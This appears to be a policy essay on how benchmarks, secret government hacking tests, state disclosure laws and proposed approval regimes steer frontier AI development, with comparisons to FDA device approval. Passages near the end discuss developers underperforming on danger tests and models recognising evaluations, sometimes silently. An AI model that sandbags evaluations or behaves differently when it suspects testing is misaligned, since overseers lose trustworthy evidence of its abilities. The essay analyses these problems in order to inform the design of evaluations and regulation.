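The benchmark scores in a model announcement show what the developer wanted people to see, which may differ from what it worked on. Suppose a new model is no better overall than the last one and has an even chance of scoring higher on each of 20 benchmarks. It will score higher on about ten, and the developer can report only those. Another developer might redirect its engineers for months to raise the same ten scores. The two announcements could be identical, even though only the second developer changed its work because of the benchmarks.

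Baack and colleagues lean toward the first interpretation and call benchmarks "narrative devices" that developers use to tell a story of progress. Only 53.7 percent of the announcements that featured the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding. Others put it under headings such as reasoning. Developers also reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had at least partly created.

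Developers don't seem to choose benchmarks for their accuracy either. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects. More than 60 percent of the test's mentions in developers' announcements came after that report. Developers apparently still wanted to be seen doing well on a famous test, which also gives them a reason to train for it.

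Developers have an incentive to aim at tests, since a high score can win customers and attention. Baack and colleagues cite *Can we trust AI benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by European Commission researchers, who described a "trust crisis" in AI evaluation and blamed it on a lack of common standards and on tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. Baack and colleagues also cite research on models trained on a benchmark's own questions, which is evidence of gaming but doesn't show that the developers neglected more valuable work.

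Researchers could test whether benchmarks steer development by choosing pairs of skills that are about equally valuable and equally hard to train, then publishing a benchmark for one skill in each pair. A year later, they could test new models on both skills, using fresh questions so that memorizing the published ones wouldn't help. If models had improved more on the skills with published benchmarks, the benchmarks would probably have influenced development.

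The evidence is clearer that the need to check solutions affects which problems go into a benchmark. In an interview published by Epoch AI, a research organization that builds benchmarks, Greg Burnham discussed a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Each problem has to be interesting and have a solution that a program can verify, constraints Burnham called "somewhat unnatural". The collection would have to leave out an important problem if no program could recognize its solution.

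### Checkable work can be hard and valuable

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture says that a wave can focus very strongly only for a short time. Yang Liang (2026) reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. The result also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

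The same announcement included a disproof, also checked in Lean, of the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of computer science papers had assumed. So an easily checked task can be one of the hardest and most valuable in its field, and evidence that tests steer developers toward checkable work isn't enough to show that they steer them toward minor work. But the proofs don't rule out the influence of tests, because a developer that prefers checkable tasks would have good reason to work on mathematics whether or not the results turned out to be valuable.

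Automatic checks may also help people take on larger problems. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can divide a problem into small pieces, solve each one and combine the solutions, confident that every piece is correct. Something similar happens in software. Epoch AI's benchmark MirrorCode asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The model can read the documentation and run the original to see exactly what output it should produce. Models had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, guessed would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. Most software projects don't have such an exact description of the finished product.

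A reliable check doesn't make a problem easy to solve. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released results on 372 open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so more than 90 percent of them produced no result in the release. OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and 27 percent as solutions to special cases.

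Even in mathematics, the check may not cover everything that matters. Only 42 percent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Another example is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, released in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a counterexample, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, and one counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture. In the accompanying papers, OpenAI also said that infinitely many such spaces exist, but the accepted proof did not cover that claim.

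### Measuring judgment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that, on some tasks, the best models are now very good at judgments such as deciding which experiment to run next. We might expect models to remain poor at such judgments if developers can train only what they can check. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and modeling human preferences. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. This separated the model's judgment from its programming skill.

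Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that needed half as much computing as the expert to reach the same score was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

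Jaffe and Sherburn could measure this kind of judgment because they deliberately chose problems with quick and reliable scoring. On four of the problems, they also tested two older models without showing them the scoring method or their scores. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the comparison understates how the models would do against people working in the same conditions.

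Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the models' solutions, and none contained a major component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' solutions did either. The short time limit, or the problems themselves, may have favored adapting known methods.

TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose a good one. Two other studies come closer to that, with weaker results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. To get a dependable answer key, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept only the judgments the researchers felt strongly about. That made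 the judgment easier to measure but probably removed many of the closest decisions.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose and rank follow-up experiments. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no clear evidence that the rankings worked better than choosing whichever experiment a model listed first.

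### When training one skill improves another

It isn't clear how the models in TasteVal became good at designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet train for this skill directly, so it may have improved as a by-product of more general progress. If so, skills can spread beyond the tasks that developers check. But outsiders don't know what the companies train on. TasteVal's problems are also scored automatically, so the skill may not have had to spread far from the tasks that developers check.

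Skills close to those a benchmark tests are the most likely to benefit. In the Epoch AI interview, Burnham was fairly confident that models that score well on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, also do well on similar questions. Running a laboratory is much less similar, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can do it.

If skills do spread, a developer may have a good reason to train on checkable tasks even if it cares only about something else. Suppose $1 million of training on coding problems raises the quality of a model's business plans by two points, while $1 million spent on experts to grade those plans raises it by one. A developer that wanted only better business plans should still train on coding. An outsider who saw the spending on coding might wrongly conclude that the developer had neglected business plans because they are hard to check.

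If the coding problems improved business plans by only half a point, spending the money on experts would improve the plans more, but a developer that could advertise its coding score might still choose the coding problems. As in the multitask model, whether the developer's incentives do harm depends on whether work on the measured skill helps or displaces work on the unmeasured one. Here, coding practice helps business plans a little but uses money that could have gone to experts.

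### What carries over from medical devices

The cost of evidence should matter at least as much for frontier models as for medical devices. A device company may already have working software and lack only the proof that the FDA requires. A frontier developer uses checks on the model's answers to train it, so without a cheap check it may be unable to build the skill at all.

Following a pioneer is less of an advantage in frontier AI than in device approval. A predicate stays useful however many companies rely on it, but a benchmark becomes less useful because its questions can leak into training data and models soon learn to answer most of them. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of about 30 hours creating each of their problems, and they keep the details secret to avoid contamination. A developer can also keep its training checks secret. Rivals may copy the general idea, but they have to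 write their own tests, so developers have less reason to wait for someone else to go first.

The part of the argument that assumes each product has one authorized task fails for frontier models. A company that builds a stroke alert has not built treatment software, but a developer that trains its model mainly on mathematics and code can still sell it to a law firm, which can try it on contracts without waiting for a contract benchmark. Outside fields such as medicine, where particular uses may need authorization, a lack of evidence doesn't keep a general-purpose model off the market. But customers get a model that is worse at contracts than it could have been if the developer had spent more on that work.

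This also makes crowding harder to identify. Researchers can try to count the companies that sell bleeding alerts, but nearly every frontier developer works on mathematics, coding and writing to some degree. Any waste would be in the money and computing power that rivals spend on the same skills after further improvement stops helping anyone. To measure that waste, researchers would need each developer's training budget for each skill and an estimate of what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

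Slow outcomes remain a problem. A frontier model might already recommend a treatment for a stroke patient, but its developer cannot automatically check whether the advice is right. Rewarding the model for agreeing with specialists would probably teach it to agree with them, but someone would still have to run a trial and wait a year to find out whether its advice helped patients walk again.

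## What official tests of frontier models reward, and how to design them

Governments now test frontier models too, and officials have begun to influence when developers release them. Most of these tests check whether a model could do harm, while the FDA checks whether a device does its job, so the two reward different choices by developers.

### The American testing framework

President Trump set up the US program on June 2, 2026, through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, several agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".

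Participation is voluntary. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two select together. Under the order, none of this authorizes a mandatory license.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had finished its framework for voluntary testing of AI models. The White House then kept the text secret, as CBS News confirmed in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments. The NSA's deputy director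 wants access to all models but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Whether the framework is a license

In August, Conner argued more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the program is voluntary in name only, mainly because of what happened to two companies in June. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

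The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the program as preapproval in practice, and so does *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. The charge therefore doesn't come only from the president's opponents. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued the opposite in June, pointing out that the order creates no license and that the administration could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress.

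Both sides can be right, because one describes the order and the other describes what officials did. The order gave nobody the power to hold back a model. The Commerce Department used a different law, and after that OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the June 12 decision was made without a formal test or agreed threshold. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had apparently prompted it.

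The American system is therefore an unusual approval regime, because officials have decided when a model may be released, but no published rule specifies what evidence a developer needs for approval. A company that makes stroke alerts can look up what the FDA accepted last time. A frontier developer is more like a company making the first device of its kind, although it can at least ask officials about a model before finishing it. The events of June changed when two companies' models were available and to whom, but they don't show that either company changed which skills it trained its models in.

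Keeping a benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models on its questions, but outside researchers then can't check whether it measures the kind of hacking that matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers don't rely on developers' money, but they already work with the agencies whose judgment they would be checking.

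### Rules that require disclosure

State laws mostly require large developers to disclose publicly how they manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits.

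The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks at an earlier stage, to help decide which models need extra scrutiny. The law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, based on criteria that include benchmark results, the range of tasks the model can do without further training, and the number of people and businesses using it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found.

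| Rules | What the developer must show | Who receives it | Does release wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | The model itself, for up to 30 days, if its hacking ability crosses a secret threshold | NSA and other agencies | Officially no, but officials have delayed one broad launch |
| California | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | The public and the state | No |
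| New York, from 2027 | A safety framework and serious incidents | The public and the state | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Similar documents, with yearly audits from 2028 | The public, the state and independent auditors | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluations, steps to reduce systemic risk, and serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | No, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |

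None of these rules requires a developer to prove that its model is good at anything useful. Unlike an FDA predicate, which might give a company a reason to prefer stroke alerts, they give a developer no direct reason to prefer mathematics to medical advice, so any steering has to come from how they treat danger.

### What tests for dangers reward

A device company wants a high score on the FDA's tests because it helps sales, but an AI developer may prefer a low score on a test of its model's hacking ability, since a high one brings scrutiny and perhaps delay. The developer could lower the score by making the model safer, or by trying less hard to bring out what the model can do. Officials who rely on the developer's own results would struggle to tell which it had done, so they have good reason to insist on testing the model themselves.

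Suppose a model would earn $10 million a day, and that exceptional skill at finding security flaws would add $200 million to its total sales but push it over the threshold. If the review delays release by 30 days and rivals take the lost sales, the delay costs $300 million, so the developer would earn more by weakening the skill. If the developer needs 20 of those days for its own final checks anyway, the review adds only 10 days and costs $100 million, so keeping the skill is more profitable. The real choice is harder because the same skill can help both people repairing flaws and attackers.

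The rules may also favor models that are easy to document. A developer that updates a model it has already tested can reuse much of its earlier paperwork, while one with an unusual design has to work out new tests and explain them. This resembles the advantage of having a predicate, but it is probably much weaker because the disclosure laws set no passing score. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is also small. It is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the developers the law covers, all of which have revenue above $500 million. A developer planning a training run slightly above the EU's threshold could shrink it to stay below, but this matters little for frontier models, which are already far above the threshold.

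Approval regimes could also shift safety work toward risks that officials can measure, because a safety team whose company needs approval has a reason to work on those first. The Center for American Progress cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects such as mass job losses. Some kinds of misuse are among the easiest risks to test for. A computer can check whether a model broke into a target machine, but no quick test can show how a model will affect employment.

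British tests have a similar focus. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems, in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute also looks for weak safeguards before and after release and helps companies fix them. Steering of this kind is welcome if it leads engineers to fix real weaknesses.

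Both effects, on releases and on safety work, are inferences from how the rules operate. The focus on hacking also has a simpler explanation. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, and the June order followed. Officials may have chosen this danger because it looked urgent, and might have chosen it even if it had been expensive to test. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether companies move safety staff onto a danger when officials introduce a test for it, even though the danger was just as well known before, but they would need staffing records that companies don't publish.

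### The case for approving models before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a full approval regime for frontier models. It opens with a drug disaster that shows what can go wrong when a company chooses its own tests. In 1937 an American drug company began selling a liquid form of a common medicine for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

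The proposal borrows mainly from the way the US aviation regulator certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose training needs more computing than some large threshold, and it has four main steps:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its safety and security measures, and how it expects the model's abilities to grow. It may not begin without permission.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
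3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may release it and the precautions it must keep taking.

*Certified Safe* argues that this should be practical because few companies can afford to train such models and those companies all follow much the same steps. As evidence that certification can work, it notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. A midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but the long-run record is still very good. Pilots, air traffic controllers and accident investigators deserve much of the credit, so the record doesn't show how much certification would achieve alone.

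Requiring approval before training could steer developers more than requiring it before sale, because they are still choosing what to build. A developer enlarging a familiar design can forecast the new model's abilities from earlier models, but one using a new method may have no idea how its model will progress, even if the method would turn out safer. The regulator could accept less precise forecasts from developers using new methods in return for more frequent checks during training.

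The hardest step is writing the list of requirements. *Certified Safe* says the list should be comprehensive and developers should be able to demonstrate every item, and it counts both the list and the experiments among its five main challenges. For now the two aims conflict, because some dangers have no test. If the regulator leaves those dangers out, the list is incomplete, and if it includes them, no model can pass. The proposal therefore urges agencies, companies and researchers to improve evaluation methods first.

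In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised doubts about copying the agency's approach. Two differences between drugs and models make these doubts reasonable. First, a pill stays the same after approval, while developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that training that needs little computing can change a model's capabilities without triggering a threshold. Second, a dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, so a trial with willing patients can reveal the problem. But a model that helps someone attack a power grid harms people who never used it, and no trial can safely reproduce that.

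### How the FDA handles broad models

The FDA has already authorized at least one product built from a broad model, DeepHealth's Chest XRay, for several findings at once. It is reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model (Hall). *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that it marks where on the image each suspected abnormality lies. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes another cleared product that flags 14 conditions from a single CT scan.

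These products are broader than an alert for one kind of stroke but much narrower than a chatbot. DeepHealth trained Chest XRay on a large collection of chest X-rays, and the product's only job is to point out things a doctor should look at. The FDA could still judge it against a stated use.

Software that drafts whole reports will be a harder case. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a feature that would write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. Like Harrison.ai's report-drafting software, the feature has breakthrough designation but not authorization.

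Testing each finding separately would not be enough for such a product. Suppose the software looks for 100 findings and falsely reports each one in 1 percent of healthy patients. If the errors are unrelated, 63 percent of healthy patients will have at least one false finding. Related errors would lower that figure, but the agency would still need to evaluate whole reports. A frontier model that answers any medical question raises the same problem, and it has no fixed list of findings to test.

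### Publishing the standard of evidence early

Regulators can draw developers toward an untried task by telling them in advance what would count as proof. Suppose the maker of the stroke-treatment software thinks the FDA is equally likely to accept a three-month study costing $2 million or to insist on a one-year study costing $5 million. If the company tries the short study first, it spends $2 million half the time and $7 million the other half, or $4.5 million on average. If the FDA told it beforehand which study was required, it would spend $3.5 million on average, saving $1 million without any lowering of the standard.

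The guidance that shortened reviews in Stern's data came too late to help the first developer, but the FDA has issued guidance earlier at least once. In November 2012 it published guidance on testing artificial pancreas systems, which adjust a patient's insulin automatically, and in September 2016 it approved the first one that could raise as well as lower the dose. Companies had been working on the idea for years before the guidance, so the guidance doesn't fully explain the approval.

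The main objection is that the agency has to choose a measure before anyone has much experience with the task. If it chooses a poor one, companies will build products that do well on it. The agency could reduce this risk by letting applicants propose a different measure and by setting a date to review its choice.

Officials could publish what a test of frontier models covers and how they score it while keeping the questions secret. The Federation of American Scientists also asks for published criteria, but only for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. Developers could not learn from those criteria what makes a model acceptable.

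### Paying the first applicant

Officials could also pay a firm to take the hard project. In the two-firm example, approval costs made the hard project worth 0.3 less to the newcomer than the easy one, so both firms chose the easy one. If officials paid slightly more than 0.3 to whichever firm took the hard project, the newcomer would choose it and the firms would again work on different projects. Their combined expected value after costs, excluding the payment, would rise from 8.6 to 11.5. If officials paid only on success, the payment would have to be slightly more than 1, because the hard project succeeds 30 percent of the time.

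The right amount depends on that chance of success, which nobody knows before someone tries. Everything else in the example stays the same throughout the table.

| Hard project's chance of success | Payment needed to move the newcomer | Society's gain if the newcomer moves |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 4.9 |
| 30% | Just above 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 20% | Just above 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | Just above 4.3 | −1.1 |

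An official who offers 0.31 wastes the money if the chance of success is 40 percent and changes nothing if it is 20 percent. A very generous payment would always move the newcomer to the riskier project, even when it should stay with the easy one. The firm probably has the best estimate of the chance, but it has a reason to understate it, since a riskier project justifies a larger payment. Officials could ask several firms for the smallest payment they would accept, though this works poorly when only one or two can do the work.

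The FDA currently does the opposite, charging $162,367 more for a De Novo request than for a 510(k) application. Removing that difference would help a small firm a little, but it would not reduce the cost of studies, which made up most of the gap in the stroke example.

The United States has tried larger rewards for drugs. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected tropical diseases has been able to receive a voucher for faster review of another drug. Companies may sell these vouchers, and some have sold for more than $100 million. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development, although companies said the vouchers had influenced their decisions. The value of a voucher also doesn't depend on how much extra incentive the company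 needed to develop the drug.

Help with review is cheaper, but it has to go to the right applicants. Breakthrough designation goes to devices that promise better treatment or diagnosis of serious conditions, and a company doesn't have to be first to get it. Aidoc and Harrison.ai received it within about five months of each other, both for products that draft radiology reports. The designation may bring useful software to hospitals sooner, but it doesn't spread companies across different tasks.

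### Releasing first and proving benefit later

A regulator could let a company sell a product on early evidence, provided the company collects evidence on outcomes afterward. Suppose the stroke-treatment software would earn $3 million a year and a two-year outcome study costs $4 million. A small firm might not be able to raise the money before it has customers, but two years of sales would cover the study.

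The FDA has approved some drugs this way since the 1990s, when it began accepting surrogate endpoints for serious diseases on condition that companies later confirm the benefit. This can leave a drug on the market for years without a confirmed benefit. The agency approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A company that expects its confirmatory trial to fail has an incentive to delay it. In the software example, each year of delay would be worth another $3 million to the company.

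Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval. For software, the agency could also make the permission expire unless the company delivers results by a fixed date. Hospitals would then have to be ready to lose a tool they rely on.

Frontier developers already release models in stages. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began 12 days before the reported approval of a wider launch. That may be long enough for partners to find a way around the safeguards, but it is too short to show whether the model's medical advice helps patients. Evidence about outcomes may also arrive after the developer has replaced the model. Staged release works only while the developer controls access, because the developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

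### Broad tests that keep changing

Developers find it harder to tailor a model to a test if they don't know which tasks it will include. Suppose an agency keeps a pool of 100 tasks and tests each model on ten of them. If developers know which ten, they can prepare for those and ignore the other 90. If the agency draws the ten at random after the developer has finished the model, preparing for any one task helps only a tenth of the time, so developers do better with improvements that help on many tasks.

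TasteVal keeps its problems secret for a similar reason, and the mathematics contest behind AIME 2025 has new questions every year. Tech Policy Press calls for giving the government authority to update its criteria for frontier models as the technology changes. It also calls for incident reporting and tests for dangerous abilities.

Varied tests are expensive to build. Each TasteVal problem took 30 hours to create, so a pool of 100 would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Testers would also have to keep replacing problems that leaked, and reuse some secret ones each year to compare new models with old ones.

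A large pool can still be lopsided, because testers will fill it with tasks they know how to score. The benchmarks that developers featured most in 2025 were nearly all for mathematics or coding. If 80 of an agency's 100 tasks were in those two areas, random draws would keep rewarding the same work. Someone has to decide how much each area should count, including areas where the available tests are poor.

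If a test changes too freely, developers also face the pioneer's problem of not knowing what will satisfy the judge. Driving examiners deal with this by telling learners which skills they need while varying the route.

All of these designs work less well if models can tell when they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

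### Leaving room for work without a score

Some work will never fit a shared benchmark, so it has to be supported without one. A frontier developer could apply Holmström and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage by reserving part of its computing power for projects that no benchmark measures. Governments can also fund such work directly. The UK's AI Security Institute supports outside research through the Alignment Project, in addition to doing its own testing.

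The best evidence for this approach comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds scientists for several years at a time and tolerates early failures. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) that these scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary government grants. Their research also moved in newer directions. But the charity chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and even a careful comparison may not remove that advantage.

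Without a score, someone still has to choose the projects. A committee may favor familiar ideas or its members' friends, and a company may relabel ordinary product work to protect its budget. A funder could have several panels choose separately, so that one group's taste doesn't decide everything, and could judge researchers on many years of work. It would also have to accept that some projects will produce nothing, and that nobody will know which ones for a long time.
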